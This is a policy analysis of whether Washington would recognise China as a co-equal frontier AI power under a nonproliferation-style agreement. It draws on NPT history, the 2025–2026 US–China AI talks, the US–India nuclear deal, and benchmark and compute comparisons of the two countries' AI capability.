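# Would the United States accept China as a recognized equal in frontier AI?

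## Background: the proposed bargain and the US–China talks of 2025 and 2026

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence are modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A few states would keep frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the means to build them, and the others would forgo it and get something in return. In this report, a bargain of this kind is a "nonproliferation-style agreement", and a state that may keep and develop frontier AI under it is a "holder". The United States and China have the strongest claim to be holders, but their rivalry makes such an agreement difficult. Their governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023. So far the talks have dealt mostly with risks, incidents and weapons, and have not addressed which states may have the technology.

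### The nuclear model

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964 but joined the treaty only in 1992. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however powerful it is or later becomes.

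The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them (Article I). The other members promise not to receive or make such weapons (Article II), and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material is not used in weapons (Article III). In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, with a promise of help from countries that already have it (Article IV). All members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). That last promise made the inequality easier to accept because it was temporary in principle, but the five still have their weapons. India, which never joined, has always objected that the treaty is discriminatory.

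An AI version would need similar terms. Holders would keep training frontier models but promise not to pass on the models or the chips and know-how behind them. Other states would forgo training runs above some threshold and open their large data centres to inspection. In return, they would presumably get access to the holders' models, some share of the economic gains, and an assurance that the holders will not race each other into a disaster. Each of these terms is harder to define than its nuclear counterpart. Training runs are also harder to detect than bomb tests, which shake the ground, because they look much like any other work in a data centre.

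Many ideas for cooperation don't require this division of countries into holders and non-holders. The UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluating frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Rules like these can apply to every country without anyone having to decide which ones count as holders, as a nonproliferation-style agreement would require.

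### Why both powers would have to be inside

If China stayed out of the bargain, American officials would have little reason to accept limits on their own laboratories while Chinese ones carried on, and a third country that had forgone frontier AI could get it from a Chinese firm. If the United States stayed out, the same two problems would arise in reverse. Amodei has argued that stricter regulation of frontier development would require the two governments to cooperate, though he also wants China kept from becoming the dominant AI power, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the September summit. The same report suggests that the two countries have little trust in each other. President Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings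 fearmongering meant to help the United States.

The nuclear precedent is only a loose guide to what happens when states stay outside an agreement. The NPT survived its first two decades without China and France, but a nuclear weapon is very hard to reproduce, and neither country was selling finished ones. A trained AI model is a set of files, and once a state outside the agreement publishes or sells them, everyone else's abstention achieves much less.

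If China joined the lower tier, as one of the states that forgo frontier AI, it would have to close down an industry it already has, accept inspections that its main rival escapes, and rely on American companies for the results. Chinese leaders have also been fairly explicit about the standing they expect. In September 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that "respect" between the two countries requires, among other things, respect for each side's development path and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The same week, President Xi Jinping told Trump that both countries are major AI powers, which compete but can also cooperate and should not be on guard against each other, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). Sputnik describes Trump's reply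 as a general call for dialogue on a technology that concerns humanity's future. A middle rank, with China allowed to hold frontier AI but under a lower ceiling than the United States, would raise a milder form of the same objection.

### The talks up to May 2026

Official US–China contact on AI began under President Biden. The two governments recognized a need for formal talks in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, rates the results as modest. The report singles out one advance, the agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems.

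At a meeting in Lima, the two presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the statement in its own summary of the meeting, but they signed no text and arranged no way to check on each other. The statement leaves open, for example, whether a president who bases a launch decision on warnings that an AI system has sorted and ranked is still in control.

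Trump returned to office in January 2025 and reached a trade deal with Xi when they met in Busan, South Korea, that October. In its summary of the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House put Chinese commitments first, on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, market access and retaliation against American companies. Of these, the commitment most closely related to AI is the promise to stop retaliating against US semiconductor manufacturers.

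Contact then became much more frequent. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, Xi came to Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

The Beijing visit, from 13 to 15 May, put AI back on the agenda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet, announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. The news about AI came from the Chinese side. Asked at a daily briefing four days after the visit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree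 on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo also called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", a description that was Beijing's own. Guo did not say when the talks would take place, what they would cover or who would attend. In a commentary published later that month, Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, which seems a fair description of an agreement to hold talks.

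### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September produced the first written terms. The two governments published separate lists of outcomes rather than a joint document. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list appears in English as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

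On AI the two lists are nearly the same text. Both have a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in or by November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The match is close enough that negotiators had very likely settled the wording together. The differences are small:

- Where the White House wrote "super intelligence", or "SI", the Chinese government wrote "AI".
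- The White House announced that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese version they "agree on the establishment" of it.
- The next exchange would take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The first difference is only in terminology, since the two labels in the September texts cover the same technology. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence because, as Trump put it, the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports a White House announcement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. No such agreement appears among China's eight outcomes, and Chinese officials went on writing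 "AI". The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about an agreement that only one of the two governments has announced.

The incident channel is the most concrete item in either list, but neither government has explained how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A nuclear hotline has an obvious subject, whereas an AI incident could be a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack carried out with a model's help, or a failure inside a company that its own government has not yet heard about. Two days before the White House published its list, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had asked the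 Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents, but the September texts do not contain one.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Associated Press wrote that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit lacked major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to keep the relationship stable for longer.

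### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described part of the dialogue's agenda in his New York speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and each would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. They would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another report of the speech, adds that the plan involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and reported finding no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

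Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The main AI result became public the next day, when Bessent described it in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, in which he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would apply to every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone picking its target, while the second applies only to major actions, which Bessent did not define. Later in the interview, he returned to the second, weaker rule.

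China's published account has neither. In the readout by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for better coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The readout does not mention military use. It uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's words and "super intelligence" for Trump's, so the two sides were still using different names. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that appears in neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese readout. It also reports Trump saying that he and Xi had not gone into a definition of superintelligence.

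The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one of 2024, but there is less evidence for it. Both governments put the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in writing. The only evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a description by one American official, Bessent, on television, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. China may well have agreed to everything Bessent described and preferred not to publish it, but the understanding is hard to treat as a commitment until a Chinese official confirms it.

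Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict, arguing in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are still unsettled.

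### The question

Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* describes Trump as treating China as a peer of the United States, and notes his talk of a "G2" that would lead the world jointly. None of the AI understandings goes that far. The two governments could carry out all of them, including the hotline, while the United States still tried to keep China permanently behind. A nonproliferation-style agreement would require Washington to accept China's frontier AI as legitimate and agree to live with it, which the talks have not addressed. Acceptance could range from continued negotiation without any statement on status to a ratified treaty, and some forms may be much easier to get than others. This report examines whether the United States would accept China as a lawful holder of frontier AI, on equal terms with itself, and in which of those forms.

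## What it would mean for the United States to recognize China's status

American officials could acknowledge China's standing in AI in ways that commit them to almost nothing, or in ways that every later president would have to deal with. A Treasury secretary can call China an AI superpower in a television interview, but a treaty that lets China train frontier models and forbids Japan to do so would be a much bigger commitment. Either could be described as "accepting China as an equal", so it helps to distinguish the possible acts before asking which ones Washington would take.

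### Four kinds of recognition

The weakest form is practical recognition, in which the United States negotiates with China over frontier AI without saying anything about its status. Sending a delegation is enough. Setting up an incident channel, for example, implies that China's models could cause an incident. But practical recognition commits Washington only to what the talks produce, and American officials can go on restricting chips and hoping that Chinese laboratories fall behind. They can undo it by no longer scheduling meetings. The formal AI talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024 had no second round under Biden.

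Under declared recognition, US officials or joint statements describe China as one of the leading AI powers. This is a fairly weak political commitment. Beijing can quote it, and a later administration may find it awkward to treat China as a minor player. Its weight depends largely on who makes it and where. A line in a joint statement carries more weight than a remark to a journalist, but either can lapse without anyone repealing it, as happened with "G2". According to Tang, in *G2 or not G2*, the former White House official Mira Rapp-Hooper recalled that senior officials popularized the term early in the Obama years. China embraced it, but Washington later turned against it because it implied that the two countries would make major global decisions without America's allies.

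Agreed equality requires a document, short of a treaty, that gives both countries the same rights and duties over frontier AI. For example, each might be free to train models up to some limit and might have to admit the other's inspectors. The document could be a joint statement, which is only politically binding, or an executive agreement, which is binding under international law. The president can make an executive agreement alone or with a law passed by both houses, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Either document would give the United States commitments to China, and a policy of keeping China permanently below the American level would be hard to reconcile with the text. A president can abandon a joint statement at any time and can usually end an executive agreement too, but any law Congress passed to support the agreement stays in force until Congress repeals it.

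The strongest form of recognition is a ratified treaty that makes China a holder of frontier AI, by name or by a criterion it meets, with rights that other states lack. Two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. The United States would then have to treat Chinese frontier AI as lawful and help hold other countries, including its own allies, to their promise not to have it.

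Leaving a treaty is legally easier than joining one. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice and without a Senate vote, and the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice. But leaving would end only Washington's own obligations. China would still be a holder for every state that stayed in, so recognition by treaty is the one kind that the United States could not take back by itself.

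The order runs from the smallest concession to the largest, but governments need not follow it. Negotiators could agree to matching inspection duties without either government describing the other as a leading power.

### Two things that recognition of status is not

Diplomatic recognition means accepting a government as the lawful government of a state. The United States recognized the People's Republic of China in 1979, by presidential decision, and no AI agreement would change that. Status under a treaty is separate from diplomatic recognition. China met the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state when the treaty came into force, nine years before the United States recognized the government in Beijing.

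Recognizing China's status is also separate from approving of its government's conduct. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview where he defended the Shenzhen understanding. Conversely, Brookings describes a Trump administration that does not champion human rights in its dealings with China or press Beijing to reform its system of government. Chinese leaders therefore face less criticism, but this gives China no rights in AI.

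### Some borderline cases

Trump himself used "G2" in a social media post around his meeting with Xi in October 2025. In *Trump's seemingly offhand reference to a 'G2' hands status to China*, Tang (2025) presented the post as giving China a standing that Beijing had sought for years. The post comes close to declared recognition, but Trump was referring to the two countries' general weight in the world, not to AI.

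Bessent came closer in May 2026, when he told CNBC from the Beijing summit that the "two AI superpowers" were going to start talking. That is declared recognition by a cabinet member. But according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he also said the talks were possible because "we are in the lead". An official can evidently put China in the top group and rank it second in the same conversation, so declared recognition is weak evidence that Washington accepts equality.

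The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is harder to classify, but it fits best as practical recognition that has produced a reciprocal promise. By Bessent's account it puts the same duty on both countries, but there is no agreed document, and the duty concerns how a military uses AI, not who may build it. If the two governments signed a text, they would have agreed equality only on that narrow subject. The rule would work just as well if China dropped out of the frontier, and Bessent seemed content with that prospect. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese efforts to build a replacement were probably many years behind. He also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

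### The US–India nuclear deal

Nuclear policy provides the most useful test of the definitions. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Both dates fell after the NPT's cutoff, so American law classed India as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it had nuclear weapons.

In July 2005 Bush received Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in Washington. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should get the same benefits as other such states. He promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India, ask Congress to adjust US law, and work with other countries to adjust international rules. Singh in turn accepted the same responsibilities as "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology, such as the United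 States". India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and not pass enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it. One would ask a holder to accept that last duty.

The wording avoided the NPT's term, "nuclear-weapon state", and left room for disagreement about what Bush had granted. The day after the meeting, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told reporters that "we are not recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*. But an Indian newspaper report filed from Washington the same day was headlined *US recognises India as nuclear state* (Dua, 2005). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) wrote that Bush had given India a long-sought seat in the "responsible" nuclear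 club and had reversed decades of American policy. *Good Day for India?*, published by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, said the statement completed an effort to get India tacitly admitted to the nuclear fold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Bilateral Agreements in 2005* says the "responsible state" sentence particularly interested many members of Congress.

Bush's words alone changed nothing in law. The Arms Control Association described three obstacles in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Congress had amended it in 1978:

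- The United States could sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state put all its nuclear facilities under inspection, which India refused to do.
- Each export licence carried the same condition.
- The act barred nuclear trade with any non-nuclear-weapon state that had exploded a device after March 1978.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary club of 45 exporting countries, had a similar rule, which the United States had led the group to adopt in 1992.

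Clearing these obstacles took three years. Congress passed exemptions for India in the 2006 Hyde Act. The suppliers' group waived its rule in September 2008, and within a month Congress approved the final cooperation agreement, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The agreement wasn't a treaty and needed only simple majorities, but the Senate vote exceeded the two-thirds that a treaty requires. India kept its weapons programme, and Singh had assured his parliament that the deal would not limit it.

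Under the definitions above, the 2005 statement is declared recognition. The 2008 package comes closest to agreed equality, but it covers only civilian trade, and on unequal terms. The Hyde Act's exemptions lapse if India tests another bomb, a condition that American law does not set for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India never got treaty status, because nobody amended the NPT. So a country can receive many of the benefits of a status without the status itself. Washington could conceivably do something similar with China, relaxing chip controls and exchanging testing methods with Chinese laboratories while American law still classed China as an adversary. Beijing might not settle for that, given how much its leaders say about respect.

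I would not lean on the parallel too heavily.

India was a friendly democracy, and part of its appeal in Washington was as a counterweight to China. The Arms Control Association quotes the former deputy secretary of state Strobe Talbott on the nuclear deal's "anti-Chinese subtext", which the State Department denied. Washington would have no such motive for an agreement that raised China's standing. India also wanted fuel and reactors that other countries controlled, whereas China already builds frontier models and would mainly want Washington to stop trying to hold its models back.

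The deal also showed how recognizing one country affects others. Within a week, Pakistan was asking for equal treatment, though Burns had already made clear that India and Pakistan would have separate relationships with Washington. Britain, France, Germany and Japan received phone calls the day after Bush and Singh had finished. An AI agreement that recognized two countries would probably lead the third- and fourth-ranked countries to request the same status.

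### Which kind is the September 2026 dialogue?

Like the 2005 statement, the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026 can be read in two ways. The first is that it acknowledges China as a serious competitor. Berkowitz read it this way, noting that Trump had treated beating China as what mattered most in AI and had now made a pact that took China's strength for granted. Commentators had already described the May summit in Beijing in similar terms. New Lines Magazine's *Friend, Rival, Trap* argues that Trump accepted China there as "a peer", and IDSA's *From American Primacy to Negotiated Bipolarity* says China came to the summit demanding recognition as a co-equal centre of power. Chinese officials encourage this reading. Three days after the September summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness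 and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

Bessent's November speech in New York gives this reading some American support. The Straits Times reported that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity" and spoke of two nations reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". The second phrase suggests that both countries lead. He then warned against illusions about their differences.

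On the second reading, the United States concedes nothing by holding the talks. Bessent said in May that he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI safety rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. His remarks suggest that the government expects to write the rules itself. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute,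 said that bold joint action is very difficult because both governments prize AI as a means of competing, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

The second reading better describes what Washington has committed to. Neither government's list of outcomes states China's rank or gives China a right to frontier AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, had every reason to publicize such a concession, but its bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), mentions only the dialogue and the incident channel. The dialogue is practical recognition, but the declared recognition comes from remarks by individual officials, chiefly Bessent, and does not appear in the agreed texts.

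A small step could change that classification. If the United States repeated Beijing's phrase about "two leading AI powers" in its next text, it would declare recognition in a far more durable form than an interview. If the two countries adopted written rules for the incident channel that required each to report the same events within the same number of hours, they would have agreed to equality in one small area.

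### The argument that treaty status is impossible

Treaty status is much further off, and there is a serious argument that no administration could grant it, even if the president wanted to. The argument has five premises.

1. US strategy excludes an equal. The declared American aim in AI is dominance, which can mean keeping a lead, setting the world's standards, or having no equal. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", ABC News reported. Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.
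2. The law requires a vote that cannot be won and closes the ways around it. With every senator present, a treaty needs 67 votes. A president who tried an executive agreement instead would run into statutes that reserve important limits on American arms for treaties or acts of Congress.
3. Congress is too hostile to China. Members would refuse to pass the laws that an agreement needed, and could use spending bills and new restrictions to wreck one that a president had made alone.
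4. Commitments to allies forbid it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe would probably end up among the states that forgo frontier AI, ranked below a country that several of them look to Washington for protection against.
5. Voters would punish it. Opponents would describe the treaty as a surrender to China, and a president or party that expected to lose an election over it would not try.

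The premises reach the weaker kinds of recognition very unevenly:

| Premise | Practical recognition | Declared recognition | Agreed equality | Treaty status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | No obstacle | Slight | Strong | Strong |
| 2. Law | No obstacle | No obstacle | Depends on the document | Strong |
| 3. Congress | Slight | Slight | Strong if it needs a law or money | Strong |
| 4. Allies | Slight | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
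| 5. Voters | Slight | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

These ratings assume that each premise is true. Even so, the premises barely count against practical recognition, which is consistent with its already happening. In his account of the talks, Bessent even reverses the argument from the first premise, presenting American superiority as the reason Washington can negotiate. Declared recognition needs no vote, but the history of "G2" suggests that allies can make it uncomfortable. For agreed equality, much depends on how the agreement is worded. The second premise probably wouldn't apply to a joint statement about notifying each other of incidents, but it might apply to a binding cap on American training runs.

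The five premises are also a weaker barrier than they seem, because they depend on one another. The Constitution sets the two-thirds threshold, but whether the vote "cannot be won" depends on how senators feel about China, which is the third premise. Senators' feelings depend partly on their voters, which is the fifth. A frightening AI accident that changed public opinion could therefore weaken three premises at once. But opponents of a treaty need only one premise to hold completely. For example, 34 senators can block a treaty even if the allies are content.

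Some of the premises are also easier to change than others. A president can replace an AI strategy by issuing a new one, so the first premise alone supports only the claim that this administration will not grant treaty status. Showing that no administration could grant it requires pointing to obstacles that outlast a president, and the clearest is the Senate's two-thirds rule.

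## What "co-equal" and "frontier AI holder" could mean, and whether China qualifies

Whether China qualifies as a frontier AI holder depends on how the treaty defines the term. On current figures, China would meet some plausible criteria and fail others, so negotiators choosing a criterion would in effect be deciding whether to admit China. They would also need to define "equal", because a country can match another in one respect and be far behind in others.

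### Four senses of equality

Two countries have equal capability if they can train models of similar ability and run them on a similar scale. They have equal rights if an agreement permits both to do the same things, and equal duties if both must accept the same limits, inspections and reporting requirements. They have an equal say if they have the same voting power in whatever body runs the agreement and the same power to block changes to it.

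Two countries can have equal legal status despite very unequal capabilities, as Britain and the United States do under the NPT. Britain has around 225 nuclear warheads, against about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, but the treaty gives both countries the same rights and duties. They also have an equal say over its text, because an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

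Members of the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, share the same basic obligations, but their votes depend largely on the size of their economies. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes, which is enough to block the most important decisions. China has about 6 percent and can't block them alone. An AI agreement could similarly give its members equal rights to train models but give the United States a veto over the inspectorate.

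Identical rules can also affect the two countries differently. If both accepted a cap on training that only American companies had reached, the cap would stop those companies at once and leave Chinese ones free to catch up. An equal right to train large models is also less useful to China while American export controls limit the chips it can buy.

This leaves some room for a bargain. The "respect" that Chinese leaders ask for is mostly about having rights and a say, whereas Bessent's remark that "we are in the lead" was about capability. In principle, Washington could grant China rights and a say while staying ahead in capability, as it does with Britain. But Britain is an ally, and Washington doesn't worry that it will catch up.

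### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates published in the second half of 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Much of the spread comes from differences in method.

The most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then, on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined the results using a technique from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ, each task *j* gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

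pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results together puts every model on one scale, and the lag is the time since American models were at the same level. For DeepSeek V4 the lag was about eight months, which put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

On the published version of the scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so this 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

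The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On public competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 respectively. DeepSeek's own report, using benchmarks the company chose, put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private tests probably deserve more weight. CAISI isn't neutral either, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", but it did commit to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

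The next Chinese release was closer to the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. Its hacking skills matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. But its PortBench score was no better than DeepSeek's.

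Then Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and several commentators concluded that the gap had nearly closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) on Arena, a site that ranks models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects more cautiously suggested that the gap, once put at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

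Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI examined only Kimi K3's hacking abilities, in preliminary tests a week after its release. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. The strongest models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, since a model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at breaking into computers. An agreement about dangerous AI would be more concerned with hacking.

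The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The data end in December 2025, around which time Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 8.7-point gap amounts to about seven and a half months.

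But converting points into months is harder than this suggests. Epoch AI compared open-weight models (models that anyone can download, many of the best of them Chinese) with closed ones and found an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The conversion is difficult partly because companies release models at irregular intervals, so two models rarely have the same score. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can count back to the next American model above the Chinese one or the next one below it, or compare smooth curves fitted to both countries' models. The three methods can easily give results that differ by several months.

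Percentages are even less informative. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The April and May figures are too far apart to come from the same measure.

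The significance of a small percentage gap also depends on the scale. Stanford's Index has taken its US–China comparison from Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers and models are rated like chess players. If the ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The ratings are a fair measure of which answers people prefer, but they don't measure how well a model handles a week of difficult engineering.

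The gap may also have stopped closing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and attributed this to export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence from 2026, with Chinese models closest on public tests and consumer tasks and furthest behind on private tests of engineering and hacking.

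### Computing power

Frontier AI also includes the means to build the models, and the United States has far more of these than China. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research updated to November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a smaller share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. This figure covers chips that Chinese companies own, but not smuggled chips or those the companies rent abroad. Smuggling may explain much of the difference. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total is about 20 million and China's 5 percent is about 1 million. Epoch's median estimate is that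 another 660,000 chips were smuggled into China through 2025, which would raise China's share to about 8 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's models are perhaps half a year behind America's, though it has about a seventh of the computing power. Its engineers evidently use chips very efficiently, learn a great deal from American models, or both. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so equally good models wouldn't give the two countries equal capability.

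### Four ways to define a holder

The simplest definition is a list of names. The United Nations Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council, and an AI treaty could name the United States and China in the same way, without anyone having to measure anything. But the US government would have to state in writing, with the Senate's approval, that China belongs in the top rank, and it could not use a neutral-sounding formula to avoid saying so. Other states would ask why they were left out, and the only answer would be that the two powers had agreed on the list.

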